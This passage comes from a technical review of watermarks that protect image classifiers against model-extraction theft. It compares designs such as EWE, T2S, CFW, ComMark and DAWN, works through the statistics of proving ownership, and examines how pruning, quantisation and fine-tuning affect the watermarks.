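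The hard-label results are surprising because the thief queried the original with the pictures the original was trained on. If the original had classified all of them correctly, the hard labels would have carried no trace of the watermark, and the copy's rate on CIFAR-10 would have been near the baseline of 0.32%. The rate was 97.56%, so the original must have misclassified some of the pictures, unless the thief also queried altered versions of them. The linear model suggests how these errors could arise, since rehearsal works partly by changing the original's answers to ordinary inputs.

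Mei and colleagues don't report how many of the thief's labels were wrong. Repeating the theft without the misclassified queries, as Zhu and colleagues did for other watermarks, would show how much T2S depends on those queries. The test might also explain why hard labels carried so much of the watermark on Tiny-ImageNet. The original classifier was only 50.01% accurate on test pictures from that dataset, so if it also got many of the queried pictures wrong, more of its labels could have carried traces of the watermark.

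A thief who knows the true labels can weaken the watermark. Mei and colleagues trained smaller networks as copies, using both the original's soft labels and the true labels of its training pictures. The watermark success rate was 73.87% for T2S on CIFAR-10 and about 60% for both versions of SSW. The T2S copy's accuracy rose to 90.18%, slightly above the original's. Few thieves would have that many labelled pictures, and those who did would have less reason to steal the classifier.

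#### Thieves who differ from the simulated one

The simulated thief in T2S uses soft labels and the original's training pictures and architecture. Real thieves may differ in all three respects, so Mei and colleagues also varied the architecture and the query data, but always used soft labels.

| Copy's architecture | CIFAR-10, original is a ResNet-18 | Tiny-ImageNet, original is a MobileViT-s |
|---|---|---|
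| ResNet-18 | 99.87% | 96.60% |
| WRN-16-4 | 99.96% | 89.93% |
| ViT-s | 80.53% | 86.07% |
| MobileViT-s | 85.20% | 93.93% |

A copy can inherit the watermark even if its architecture differs from the original's. ViT-s kept the least of the watermark on both datasets, but it also learned the main task worst, so a thief who chose it to avoid the watermark would get a worse classifier. Changing the query data made even less difference. With pictures from four datasets, the rate was at least 99.76% on CIFAR-10 and 94.48% on CIFAR-100. Combining hard labels with unfamiliar pictures or a different architecture would be a harder test.

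The choice of trigger matters less once the owner uses rehearsal. Without rehearsal, CIFAR-10 copies had a watermark success rate of 52.33% for pictures from outside the task and 3.73% for T2S's stamped pictures. With it, the rates were 94.47% and 99.87%. The choice of classes can still matter. The copy's rate averaged 99.27% over all pairs of source and target classes in CIFAR-10, but fell to 78% when the owner stamped cats and labelled them "dog". The original models averaged 88.34% accuracy, a loss of about 1.7 points, which is over three times the loss for the truck and frog pair in the main experiment.

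### Grouping unrelated pictures into one class

Xiao and colleagues designed the class-feature watermark (CFW) partly to make it harder for a thief to remove. The owner collects pictures from several classes outside the classifier's task and gives them all the same label. A classifier not copied from the owner's should assign such varied pictures to many different classes, while the marked original treats them as a single, made-up class. This trigger set is 0.2 to 0.3% of the size of the ordinary training data, and in the experiments it had no classes in common with the thief's queries.

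After ordinary training on both kinds of picture, the owner fine-tunes the original with two additional losses:

$$L=L_{Cri}-\lambda_1L_{RepS}+\lambda_2L_{CD^2}$$

$L_{Cri}$ preserves the original's answers to ordinary pictures and triggers. $L_{RepS}$, the representation similarity loss, does the same job as EWE's nearest-neighbour term but compares only averages. If $m_w^{(l)}$ and $m^{(l)}$ are the average activations in layer $l$ for triggers and for ordinary pictures, it is

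$$L_{RepS}=\sum_{l=l_0}^{L}\left|\frac{m_w^{(l)}\cdot m^{(l)}}{\|m_w^{(l)}\|\,\|m^{(l)}\|}\right|$$

This adds up the cosine similarities from a chosen layer $l_0$ onwards. The minus sign in the total loss means that training increases them.

The other loss keeps the triggers together. They show very different things, so the theft can distort their activations in different ways and break up the made-up class. Xiao and colleagues argue that the distortion mostly follows the directions in which the activations for ordinary pictures vary. With those directions as the columns of a matrix $V$, and $z_i$ as the last hidden layer's activations for trigger $i$, the loss is

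$$L_{CD^2}=\frac{1}{N_w^2}\sum_{i,j}\left|(z_j-z_i)V\right|$$

where $N_w$ is the number of triggers. Suppose the activations have two dimensions and ordinary pictures vary only along the first. Triggers at (2, 1) and (2, 5) add nothing to the loss, because they differ only in the second dimension. Triggers at (2, 1) and (6, 1) add to it, since the theft could move them differently.

Xiao and colleagues tested each part separately on CIFAR-10, where an unmarked classifier was 93.55% accurate. Entanglement is the lowest similarity in any layer, as they measured it in the previous section. Spread is how much the triggers' activations vary in the copy, in the researchers' units.

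| Fine-tuning | Original's accuracy | Entanglement in the original | Copy's watermark success rate | Spread in the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither loss | 93.70% | 0.19 | 57.33% | 10.30 |
| EWE's loss | 90.13% | 0.85 | 73.33% | 11.12 |
| $L_{RepS}$ only | 93.31% | 0.92 | 92.00% | 8.17 |
| $L_{CD^2}$ only | 93.40% | 0.04 | 68.67% | 2.47 |
| Both (CFW) | 93.26% | 0.75 | 91.33% | 2.74 |

$L_{RepS}$ gets the watermark into the copy. Adding $L_{CD^2}$ doesn't increase the success rate further, but it reduces the spread by about two-thirds. Xiao and colleagues also use a looser measure, which counts a second answer that many triggers may share. They credit $L_{CD^2}$ with raising the score on this measure from 70.00% to 94.00%, but $L_{RepS}$ alone also gives 94.00%.

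The table also weakens their claim that entanglement determines what survives. With $L_{CD^2}$ alone, entanglement was almost zero, yet more of the watermark survived than with neither loss. EWE's loss produced more entanglement than the full method, but its success rate was 18 points lower. Similar averages evidently help, but how the individual triggers are arranged must matter too.

CFW lowered accuracy by 0.29 points on CIFAR-10 and by 2.70 points on the larger photographs of ImageNette. By the looser measure, ImageNette copies made with MExMI scored 86.67% and those made with ActiveThief scored 83.33%, against a baseline of 11.35%.

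### Compressed pictures as triggers

*ComMark*, from December 2025, makes image compression itself the trigger. It splits each picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and uses the discrete cosine transform to describe each block as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It then rounds the strength $F$ of each pattern to a multiple of a step $Q$:

$$F_q=\text{Round}\left(\frac{F}{Q}\right)\times Q$$

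Rounding in steps of 20 turns a strength of 27 into 20 and a strength of 8 into 0. The steps are larger for fine patterns, so rounding mostly removes detail that people hardly notice. The owner rebuilds the picture from the rounded strengths and gives it the assigned label. The change covers the whole picture, so every part can help trigger the watermark.

The owner does this to 10% of the training pictures, many more than the other designs use, and labels them all with one class. The training loss has four parts:

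$$L=L_{pri}+\alpha L_{wm}+\beta L_{attk}+\gamma L_{sim}$$

The first two are the classification losses on ordinary pictures and triggers. $L_{attk}$ is the same loss on cropped, blurred and otherwise altered versions of both, so that the original learns to distinguish the chosen compression from other changes. $L_{sim}$ pulls together the features of pictures with the same label and pushes apart those of pictures with different labels, which entangles the triggers with real pictures of the assigned class, much as EWE does. ComMark simulates changes to the pictures during training, whereas SSW and T2S simulate the theft.

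On CIFAR-10, the watermark lowered accuracy by 1.67 points, from 89.79% to 88.12%. Knockoff copies had watermark success rates of 98.93% with soft labels and 94.45% with hard labels, but were only 72.32% and 53.80% accurate. On traffic signs, the soft-label copy had a success rate of 100% but an accuracy of 4.69%, so it may have given the assigned answer to almost every input. The CIFAR-10 results are more convincing, though even a watermark of abstract images reached 74% with soft labels in the same tests. The high rates may therefore be partly due to how the researchers trained the copies, and they aren't comparable with T2S's.

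The original might also give the assigned answer to honest customers' ordinary photographs, because ComMark's trigger closely resembles the effect of saving a photograph as a JPEG at quality 90, which people do all the time. The researchers tested two other compression formats, JPEG2000 and WEBP, on CIFAR-10. The original gave the assigned answer to 14.50% of the JPEG2000 pictures and 18.99% of the WEBP pictures, while an unmarked model gave it to 9.48% of the triggers. An owner should test ordinary JPEGs before using this watermark in a public service.

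### Changing the answers

DAWN does not need the thief to discover the triggers, because they are the thief's own queries, answered with false labels. It relies on the copy, rather than the original, having enough spare capacity to memorise those labels.

The owner sets the share of false answers by dividing the number of triggers needed as evidence by the number of queries a useful theft would take. For a CIFAR-10 ResNet-34, Szyller and colleagues wanted 109 triggers from 100,000 queries, or 0.109%. An honest customer who sends 10,000 pictures would get about 11 false answers and couldn't tell which they were, even by sending the same pictures again.

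Deliberate mistakes hardly matter in sorting holiday photographs, but Chakraborty and colleagues object that they can be unacceptable in tasks such as detecting malware or diagnosing cancer. Even if average accuracy falls only slightly, a patient could get a false diagnosis.

Szyller and colleagues tested DAWN against two attacks. The first, Knockoff, used soft labels to copy ResNet-34 classifiers. Its copies learned all of the false answers on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, and 93.54% on Caltech-256. The second used hard labels and queries generated from a few seed pictures to copy smaller networks. Its copies learned 100% of the false answers on MNIST, 98.23% on traffic signs and 71.17% on CIFAR-10. The false answers made little difference to the copies' accuracy, except on MNIST, where it fell from 95% to 78.93%.

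#### Training that resists memorisation

A thief can use regularisation, which discourages a network from memorising odd examples. In tests with 250 false labels, Szyller and colleagues applied dropout, this time while training a small CIFAR-10 network. At the end of training, the watermark success rate was 25% with dropout and 73% without it, while accuracy was 75% and 76% respectively. They argue that a thief would need extra labelled pictures to know when to stop such training, but here the thief could have trained to the end and lost only one point of accuracy.

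Even with regularisation, the larger CIFAR-10 networks learned at least 97% of the false answers by the end of training. This helps the owner, because a thief who wants an accurate copy will probably choose a large network. The thief could also throw away a random half of the answers, which would remove about half of the triggers, but would then have to buy twice as many answers to keep the same amount of training data.

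#### Averaging the replies

A more serious threat comes from asking almost the same question several times. Because DAWN's basic version hashes the exact picture, changing a single pixel gives an independent decision. The thief can send three nearly identical versions of each picture and keep the majority answer. At a rate of $r=0.109\%$, the chance that at least two of the three answers are false is about

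$$3r^2\approx0.0000036$$

If the thief queried each picture three times and took the majority answer, they would expect fewer than one false answer over 100,000 pictures, compared with 109 from single queries. With soft labels, the thief could average the probabilities instead.

Szyller and colleagues foresaw this and proposed hashing a simplified description of the picture, which records only whether each activation in a middle layer of the original model is above or below its usual value. Similar pictures should then get the same description, and so the same decision about whether to falsify the answer. On MNIST, between 74% and 93% of slightly altered versions of the falsified queries kept both the decision and the original model's underlying answer, with lower figures for larger alterations. A majority vote over such versions would therefore usually return the false answer.

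However, the experiments on real thefts hashed the exact pictures, so their survival rates don't show whether the watermark survives a thief who averages replies. Chakraborty and colleagues' criticism that DAWN doesn't withstand similar queries applies to the version in those tests. With the improved version, an honest customer who doubts an answer and photographs the same object again might get the same false answer.

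DynaMarks, an alternative from Chakraborty and colleagues, changes the probabilities that the classifier returns. When the top probability falls within a secret range, DynaMarks moves a small random amount of it to another class, chosen using secret odds. For example, it might change 0.81 for "truck" and 0.01 for "frog" to 0.76 and 0.06. The customer still gets "truck", but a thief who uses soft labels trains the copy on the shifted probabilities. Averaging wouldn't necessarily remove the watermark, because the secret odds also determine the average shift. However, a thief who receives only hard labels gets no trace of the watermark as long as the top class stays the same.

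### What each design assumes about the thief

The owner must choose a watermark design before knowing who will steal the classifier or how. The designs differ in which wrong assumption about the thief would do the most damage.

| Design | What the watermark relies on | A thief who could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| EWE | Queries activate features shared with the target class | Gets only hard labels |
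| MEA-Defender | Queries contain the triggers' parts and traces of the watermark | Removes misclassified queries |
| Margin-based | Queries fall near the relabelled pictures | Uses mostly unrelated pictures |
| SSW and T2S | The real copy learns much as the simulated one did | Gets hard labels for many classes, or adds true labels |
| CFW | Queries activate features shared with the made-up class | Uses pictures that activate very different features |
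| ComMark | The copy learns the original's response to missing detail | Uses queries that reveal little about that response |
| DAWN | The copy memorises individual answers | Averages replies to similar pictures |

The entries for CFW and ComMark follow from their designs, and DAWN's follows from the arithmetic for its basic version. The other entries have experimental support. None of these thieves is certain to succeed. For example, T2S still passed on 68.68% of its watermark with hard labels on CIFAR-100.

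DAWN also depends on the owner seeing every query. If the owner sells the classifier as part of a phone or camera, a thief can query it on the device without contacting the owner's server. The designs that change training still work, because the watermark is already in the original's parameters. Chakraborty and colleagues developed DynaMarks partly for such devices, using cheap extra hardware to alter the probabilities.

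An owner who runs the service could combine DAWN with T2S, since DAWN changes the answers and T2S changes the training. A thief who averaged replies to remove DAWN's false answers would get a cleaner record of the original model's own answers, which carry the T2S watermark. The owner would have to check that each method still works when used with the other, and both would make the service less accurate for honest customers.

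## How much of the watermark must survive to prove ownership?

How much of the watermark must survive depends on the false-positive baseline, which is how often innocent models give the assigned answers to the triggers. If a suspect model matches on 19 of 100 triggers, that is strong evidence of copying when innocent models average 10 matches, but hardly any evidence when they average 17 or 18. Researchers disagree about this baseline even for the same watermark.

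### Nineteen matches in a hundred

The owner starts by assuming that the suspect is innocent and gives the assigned answer to each trigger with probability $p$, the false-positive baseline. If the answers are independent, the chance of at least $k$ matches in $n$ queries is

$$P(X\ge k)=\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}\,p^{\,j}(1-p)^{n-j}$$

For $n=100$, $k=19$ and $p=0.10$, this comes to 0.0046. An innocent model would get at least 19 matches only about once in 220 tests, so the owner can reject the assumption of innocence at the usual 95% confidence level, which accepts a 5% risk of accusing an innocent model. With $p=0.175$, the result is 0.386. More than a third of innocent models would get at least 19 matches, so the accusation fails. The owner would need at least 16 matches when $p=0.10$ and at least 25 when $p=0.175$.

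Jia and colleagues estimated how many queries the owner of an EWE-watermarked classifier would need to prove ownership of a copy. They used a t-test, which compares average rates, and assumed that innocent models give triggers their assigned class at the rate of random guessing, 10% for ten classes. They consider this a cautious upper limit because a well-chosen trigger shouldn't look like its assigned class. If the copy's watermark success rate is above 23%, the owner needs only 30 queries, the minimum for their normal approximation. At 18.74%, their lowest rate for EWE, the owner needs just under 100.

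The 18.74% is an average over CIFAR-10 copies that varied widely (±12.3 points), so the owner would need many more queries for some copies. The paper's results table lists 18.74% as the rate after subtracting the baseline, but the query estimate seems to use it as the raw rate. If the table is right, the raw rate was higher and the owner would need fewer queries than estimated.

Chance also affects whether the owner can prove theft. With a 10% baseline and 100 queries, a copy whose true rate is 18.74% reaches the necessary 16 matches about 79% of the time, so the owner would miss about one such copy in five. With a 17.5% baseline, the owner would need about 2,500 queries for a 50% chance of proving that the same copy was stolen.

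The formula treats the 100 triggers as independent evidence, which they may not be. If they all have the same mark and the same label, an innocent model that mistakes one for the assigned class will probably mistake others too. Suppose half of all innocent models have a 5% chance of matching each trigger and the other half have a 15% chance. The average is still 10%, but the chance that an innocent model gets 19 or more matches rises from 0.5% to about 8%. The owner therefore has to know how much the match rate varies among innocent models, as well as its average.

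### Setting a threshold from unmarked models

Lukas and colleagues needed a decision threshold for each watermark they tested, but found no method for setting one in the original papers. For each watermark, they generated 100 random trigger sets of 100 triggers and tested every set on 30 unmarked CIFAR-10 classifiers and 20 unmarked ImageNet classifiers. They then fitted a normal distribution to the results and set the threshold so that an unmarked model had a 5% chance of exceeding it.

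| Watermark | Threshold, CIFAR-10 | Threshold, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract images, random labels | 15.04% | 0.66% |
| Fixed mark, one label | 7.17% | 0.18% |
| Noise, one label | 48.67% | 2.29% |
| EWE | 5.18% | 16.38% |

The thresholds for the abstract images almost exactly match the binomial formula. With ten classes, the baseline is 10% and the standard deviation for 100 triggers is 3 points, so the threshold should be about $10+1.645\times3=14.9\%$. The same calculation for ImageNet's 1,000 classes gives 0.62%.

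Noise is very different, with a CIFAR-10 threshold of 48.67%. That figure is the highest among several settings, but it is still far above chance. An innocent network may put most noisy pictures into a single class, which will sometimes be the assigned one. Many pictures would then match at once.

EWE's threshold on ImageNet is also far above the chance rate of 0.1%. In the version that Lukas and colleagues describe, the owner picks as source and target the two classes that the network represents most similarly. ImageNet has many classes that are hard to tell apart, including dozens of dog breeds, so an independently trained network could easily confuse such a pair. Jia and colleagues instead recommend a target class whose meaning is clearly different from the source's.

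Lukas and colleagues conclude that owners must set a threshold for their own model and dataset. The unmarked models used to set it should resemble the models rivals are likely to use, since architecture and training can both change the baseline.

### Testing many suspects

A 5% risk of a false accusation may be acceptable when an owner tests a single suspect, but it may be too high when the owner tests every competing service. Suppose there are 100 services, and five are copies with a true watermark success rate of 18.74%. If innocent services match 10% of the time, a threshold of 16 matches in 100 queries would flag about four of the copies and about four of the 95 innocent services, so only about half of the accusations would be right.

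The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests. For 100 suspects, each test can have only a 0.05% risk of a false accusation. The table gives the number of matches an owner would need in 100 independent queries.

| False-positive baseline | One suspect (5% risk) | 100 suspects (0.05% risk each) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 7 |
| 10% | 16 | 22 |
| 17.5% | 25 | 32 |

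Requiring 22 matches nearly eliminates false accusations when the baseline match rate is 10%, but a copy with an 18.74% match rate would pass the test only about 24% of the time. Sending 300 triggers instead of 100 would raise that chance to more than 80%. A copy with a 60% match rate would almost always exceed every threshold in the table, so a watermark that survives well makes it much easier to catch copies without accusing innocent rivals.

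DAWN has the same problem with customers, because each one has a separate trigger set. If an owner with 1,000 customers compared a suspect model with every trigger set at the 5% level, about 50 customers would look guilty by chance. DAWN can use a much stricter threshold, because copies of a model it protects usually learn most of the false answers.

Very strict thresholds are hard to check, however. Thirty unmarked models are too few to measure directly what happens once in 2,000 cases, so the owner has to assume that the normal curve fits even at its extremes.

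### Why three groups got such different results for EWE

Three groups measured how much of EWE's watermark reaches a copied CIFAR-10 classifier. All used ResNet-18, but their results range from 0.60% to 99.65%.

| | Jia and colleagues | Mei and colleagues | Xiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Original's training pictures | Original's training pictures | Mostly unrelated ImageNet pictures |
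| Original's rate | 25.74%, baseline subtracted | 100% | 99.88% |
| Unmarked models' rate | Already subtracted | 0.00% | 17.53% |
| Copy's rate | 18.74%, baseline subtracted | 15.00% soft labels, 0.60% hard labels | 99.65% |
| Copy's rate above baseline | 18.74 points | 15.00 and 0.60 points | 82.12 points |

Subtracting the baseline accounts for only 17.5 points of the difference between Jia and colleagues' result and that of Xiao and colleagues. Much of the difference arises because Jia and colleagues' original model had learned only about a quarter of the watermark. If it had learned all of the watermark and the copy had still kept 73% of that, the two results would have been much closer.

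The original classifier tested by Mei and colleagues had learned the whole watermark, and its soft-label copy kept 15.00% of it. Jia and colleagues' figure is similar, at 18.74%, but most of their watermark was lost at a different stage, so the Mei result does not confirm theirs.

The hardest results to reconcile are those of Mei and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues, whose original models both had almost the complete watermark. Mei and colleagues' two results show that the type of label matters. Xiao and colleagues don't state which type their thief received, but even soft labels gave Mei and colleagues only 15.00%. The query data may account for some of the remaining difference, because unfamiliar pictures sometimes transfer more of a watermark to the copy than the original model's training pictures.

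The triggers probably also differed. Jia and colleagues marked photographs of house numbers. Mei and colleagues ran code published by Lukas and colleagues, whose paper describes marking pictures from one of the classifier's own classes. Xiao and colleagues used a trigger set equal to 5% of the training data, with settings they had optimised. The three papers don't separate these effects. Stealing Xiao and colleagues' original classifier with Mei and colleagues' queries and soft labels would show whether the watermark or the method of theft explains the difference.

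The baselines are just as hard to reconcile. Xiao and colleagues' unmarked models averaged 17.53%, over three times the threshold that Lukas and colleagues set for EWE on CIFAR-10. An owner who used that threshold with Xiao and colleagues' triggers would routinely mistake unmarked models for stolen copies.

One possible cause is an optional step in EWE that alters the triggers to make them easier to entangle with the target class. Jia and colleagues balance it with another step that makes an independent model less likely to assign the triggers to that class. If the balance is wrong, any network could classify the triggers as the target class, so the owner should measure the baseline on the finished trigger set.

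The disagreement can change the outcome of a dispute. Any reasonable test would identify Xiao and colleagues' copies as stolen. Mei and colleagues' soft-label copies would on average exceed the 5.18% threshold but not a 17.5% baseline. Their hard-label copies' rate of 0.60% is too low to rely on. Although their unmarked models scored 0.00%, zero matches in 500 independent answers would still be compatible with a true baseline of 0.6%.

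Lukas and colleagues found that EWE stayed above their threshold when the thief trained a copy from scratch on soft labels, but not when the thief started with a pre-trained network.

### One match in ten

The margin-based watermark was presented as robust to extraction, but Xiao and colleagues found a watermark success rate of 10% on CIFAR-10 copies, the same rate as for their unmarked models.

That 10% is a rough estimate based on one match, because Xiao and colleagues followed the original design and used only ten triggers. Every unmarked model also got exactly one match, perhaps because one trigger's random label happened to be its true class. With ten triggers and a 10% baseline, an owner needs four matches to prove ownership, and a copy that kept 30% of the watermark would reach four only about 35% of the time.

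The small trigger set doesn't explain the conflict with Zhu and colleagues' results, though. They measured a match rate of 78.60% on copies, and 53.4% after removing the misclassified queries. In Xiao and colleagues' five runs, no copy matched more than two triggers. If the true rate had been 53.4%, a single copy would have had about a 3% chance of matching so few, and five such copies in a row would have been extremely unlikely.

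The results may differ mainly because the thefts used different queries. But the original models also differed. Xiao and colleagues' model was unusually inaccurate, so their training settings may not have suited the method. Stealing Zhu and colleagues' model with mostly unrelated pictures would show how much the claimed robustness depends on the thief's choice of queries.

MEA-Defender's results have also been hard to reproduce. Mei and colleagues left it out of their main comparison because they couldn't get a reproducible result for it to compare with their own.

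This matters less for proving ownership than the disagreement over EWE does. Xiao and colleagues' unmarked models matched only 0.96% of MEA-Defender's triggers, so even a copy that kept 20% of the watermark would provide strong evidence.

### Counting two labels

CFW, the watermark that groups unrelated pictures into one made-up class, has an unusual test. Xiao and colleagues noticed that when a thief tries to remove the watermark, many triggers can move together from the assigned label to one other label. In one experiment, the ordinary success rate fell from 100% to 19.60%, but the triggers' internal activations still formed a tight cluster. The researchers therefore add the shares of triggers that receive either label:

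$$WSR_{LC}=WSR(y_{\text{assigned}})+WSR(y_{\text{second}})$$

They call this label clustering. It needs only the suspect model's hard labels, whereas checking the cluster itself would require access to its internal activations.

Counting a second label also gives a model that wasn't copied another way to match. If its answers are spread evenly over ten classes, the baseline doubles from 10% to 20%, and the owner needs 28 matches in 100 instead of 16. Xiao and colleagues' unmarked models matched less often than 20%, at 12.00% on CIFAR-10 and between 6.67% and 15.39% on the other four datasets, which included text and audio.

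These baselines are valid only if the owner chooses the second label before testing the suspect model. If the owner looks at the suspect's answers first and picks the most common other label, even an innocent model with evenly spread answers will typically score about 25%.

This gets much worse when an innocent model gives some labels far more often than others. Suppose it gives the assigned label to 6 of 100 triggers, "cat" to 5 and "deer" to 30, perhaps because many of the pictures show grass. The score is 11% if the owner registered "cat" beforehand, but 36% if the owner picks "deer" afterwards. If innocent models were assumed to score 20% on average, a score of 36% or more would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tests, so the owner would appear to have overwhelming proof.

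Xiao and colleagues suggest a way to predict the second label. For each class, the owner finds the main direction of variation in the activations of ordinary pictures, then picks the class whose direction is most opposed to the assigned class's direction. The prediction isn't always reliable, because the triggers may move to different labels or spread over several. The researchers recommend assigning the watermark to a class with only one likely second label.

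An owner who chooses the second label afterwards could still run a fair test by choosing it the same way for every unmarked model. The baseline would then include the advantage of picking the best label.

CFW has two further safeguards. The owner can use a pre-trained model to select triggers that an innocent classifier would spread over many classes. The owner also makes no claim if the triggers differ too much from the classifier's ordinary pictures, since an innocent model may put all sufficiently strange pictures into the same class. Xiao and colleagues measure similarity on a scale from 0 to 1 and require a score above 0.98.

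Whether the second label is worth the extra risk depends on how much of the watermark survives. Before any removal attempt, using the second label raised the average rate for CIFAR-10 copies only from about 91% to 94%, and either rate would have been ample proof of ownership. The second label is most useful when the assigned label alone gives a result close to the threshold, but a careless choice of second label also does the most harm in that case.

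### When the accuser is dishonest

The binomial test assumes that the owner made the trigger set honestly, and Asokan's warning about adversarial examples shows how the test can fail otherwise. Suppose an accuser registers 100 altered pictures that independent models tend to misclassify in the same way, and these models give the registered answers for 60 of them. A judge who assumed a 10% baseline would find overwhelming evidence against each of these independent models.

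The thresholds of Lukas and colleagues wouldn't help, because they come from randomly generated trigger sets and this accuser has selected an unusual one. The judge would have to measure the baseline for the registered trigger set, using models that neither side supplied. If those models also gave the registered answers, the claim would fail.

An accuser could instead query one suspect's model and tailor the pictures to it, so that unrelated models wouldn't react to them. A timestamp showing that the pictures were registered before the suspect's model existed rules this out. The judge therefore needs both the timestamp and the test on unrelated models.

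Some watermarks put innocent models at risk even when the owner is honest. In a scheme called Frontier Stitching, the triggers are adversarial examples, some of which fail to fool the original model, and the original learns to classify all of them correctly. Lukas and colleagues point out that a rival can raise its own model's success rate on these triggers through adversarial training, without querying the original, so a company that was only making its classifier more secure could come under suspicion. They had to set the threshold at 53.30% on CIFAR-10 and 71.64% on ImageNet.

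The thief can also falsely claim ownership by adding a second watermark to the stolen copy, which is called a piracy attack. Xiao and colleagues tested this against CFW on CIFAR-10. In the copies, the thief's watermark scored 57.60% when it used the same label as the owner's and 32.00% when it used another, while the owner's scored at least 92.70%. But the higher score doesn't prove who owns the model, because with a baseline near 12% and enough triggers, both watermarks would pass the test. Xiao and colleagues rely on timestamps to show which claim came first.

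Jia and colleagues propose removing the pirate's watermark by pruning the copy and training it further on the original model's answers. In their experiment, this erased the pirate's watermark after they had pruned less than 10% of the neurons, and the owner's watermark survived. But using this method to settle a dispute requires access to the copy's parameters and a decision about whose model should supply the answers, which is what the parties disagree about.

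A judge could also ask both sides to submit the model they claim to have trained first. The thief's model would probably contain both watermarks, and the owner's only one. The thief could try to defeat this test by registering adversarial examples that the owner's original also misclassifies, so the judge would still need to check the dates and measure a baseline for each trigger set.

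## What do fine-tuning, compression and a second copying do to the stolen model?

If the owner designed the watermark to survive theft, compressing a copy usually ruins its accuracy before it destroys the watermark. The effects of fine-tuning and a second copying vary more and depend heavily on where the thief gets pictures and labels. Correct labels can weaken even a strong watermark, but a thief with enough of them could have trained a good classifier without stealing one.

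Developers use fine-tuning, compression and repeated copying for ordinary reasons, such as fitting a classifier onto a phone. None of these methods involves searching for the watermark, so a thief may weaken it without trying to.

### Watermark success rate against accuracy

The thief can usually choose how strongly to process the copy, for instance by pruning more parameters or training for longer. Plotting the copy's watermark success rate against its accuracy at each strength gives a curve that starts at the untouched copy and shows how much accuracy the copy loses as the watermark weakens. The final watermark success rate means little without the accuracy, since anyone can erase a watermark by destroying the classifier.

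The table gives two invented curves. The owner has 100 triggers and a false-positive baseline of 10%, so they need 16 matches to prove ownership.

| Processing | Copy A, accuracy | Copy A, watermark | Copy B, accuracy | Copy B, watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 62% | 88% | 62% |
| Mild | 80% | 61% | 87% | 35% |
| Strong | 55% | 50% | 86% | 12% |
| Severe | 30% | 12% | 70% | 9% |

Copy A's curve favours the owner, because it runs a long way to the left before it drops. Copy B's favours the thief, because it drops almost straight down. The accuracy a thief must give up to escape detection is

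$$C=Acc(g_0)-\max\{Acc(g_s): WSR(g_s)<\tau\}$$

where $g_0$ is the untouched copy, $g_s$ is the copy after processing of strength $s$, and $\tau$ is the rate the owner needs, here 16%. This cost is 58 points for Copy A and 2 points for Copy B.

A real thief can't plot the curve without the trigger set, but might reasonably increase the strength until accuracy starts to drop. Doing this to Copy A would leave nearly all of the watermark in place.

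A high watermark success rate at the far left of the curve can be misleading, because a ruined classifier may give the same output for every input. In the two-input network of Jia and colleagues, setting $w_3$ to zero makes the original's total $x_1+2x_2+1$ on ordinary inputs and $x_1+1$ on triggers. Both totals are always positive, so the network outputs 1 for every input. Its watermark success rate is 100%, but its accuracy on ordinary inputs is only 50%. To interpret a high rate in a badly damaged copy, researchers need to compare it with the rate in unmarked models that have the same damage.

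### Pruning

Weight pruning removes the parameters closest to zero. Each of them contributes little to the network's output, so a thief can remove many before accuracy drops.

When Mei and colleagues pruned copies of their T2S originals, removing less than half of the parameters hardly changed accuracy or the watermark. Beyond 50%, accuracy fell sharply, but the watermark success rate stayed above 90% until they had removed about 70%. This favors the owner, because pruning damages the copy's accuracy before it removes the watermark. They saw the same pattern when they pruned the originals, and suggest that the parameters behind the watermark are less likely to be pruned than those behind the main task.

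The watermark may also survive longer because recognising one stamped pattern and answering "frog" is easier than telling ten classes apart. Suppose pruning shifts the difference between two classes' scores by up to 2. A photograph on which "deer" leads "horse" by 1 may then get the wrong answer, while a trigger on which "frog" leads by 8 will not. Some of the high rate may also come from damaged networks answering "frog" too often, and pruning unmarked classifiers by the same amount would show how much.

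Jia and colleagues removed whole neurons, starting with those that ordinary inputs activated least. This should work well against an ordinary watermark, whose neurons contribute little to the main task, but less well against EWE, whose watermark shares neurons with the main task. On both datasets tested, reducing the EWE watermark below 20% lowered the copy's accuracy by more than 40 points. The researchers point out that a thief would do better to train a new model from scratch.

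This result helps only owners whose watermark is well above 20% in the copy before pruning. EWE's watermark averaged 18.74% in its CIFAR-10 copies.

### Lower numerical precision

Networks commonly store each parameter in 32 bits. Quantisation uses fewer, and $b$ bits can represent only $2^b$ different values. If the parameters lie between −1 and 1 and the available values are evenly spaced, the distance between neighbouring values is

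$$\Delta=\frac{2}{2^b-1}$$

Rounding moves a parameter by at most half the distance between adjacent allowed values, or about 0.004 with 8 bits and 0.067 with 4 bits. It affects the parameters used for the watermark and the main task alike, so whichever task tolerates more error should survive coarser rounding.

Reducing the precision of the T2S copies to as low as 8 bits barely changed their accuracy or watermark success rate. At 4 bits, accuracy began to fall sharply, but the watermark success rate remained above 95% on both CIFAR datasets. The original models behaved similarly, losing more than five points of accuracy at 4 bits while their watermark success rate stayed at 100%. So the watermark is likely to survive if a thief shrinks a T2S copy this way to fit a small device.

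### Further training

Fine-tuning can erase a watermark because nothing in the new training data tells the network to keep the assigned answers. A linear model shows what determines the damage. Suppose the copy answers an ordinary input $x$ with $\theta\cdot x$, and the thief trains it towards a label $y$ by reducing half the squared error, with step size $\eta$. One training step changes the copy's answer to a trigger $w$ by

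$$\Delta(\theta\cdot w)=-\eta\,(\theta\cdot x-y)\,(x\cdot w)$$

The change is zero if $x$ and $w$ are orthogonal, or if the label matches the answer the copy already gives. A thief who continues training on the original's answers should therefore do little damage to the watermark once the copy has learned them. Training on correct labels can do more damage, because they differ from the copy's answers wherever the copy has learned the original's mistakes. This reasoning applies only roughly to deep networks, because their internal features change during training.

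#### Fine-tuning the original

The broadest fine-tuning tests were run on original classifiers rather than copies. In *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Heng and colleagues (2025) watermarked CIFAR-10 classifiers with five methods, including EWE and the method of Adi and colleagues. They then fine-tuned each classifier for 50 epochs on about 15,000 correctly labelled pictures that it hadn't seen. This setup represents a thief who has obtained the original classifier's file.

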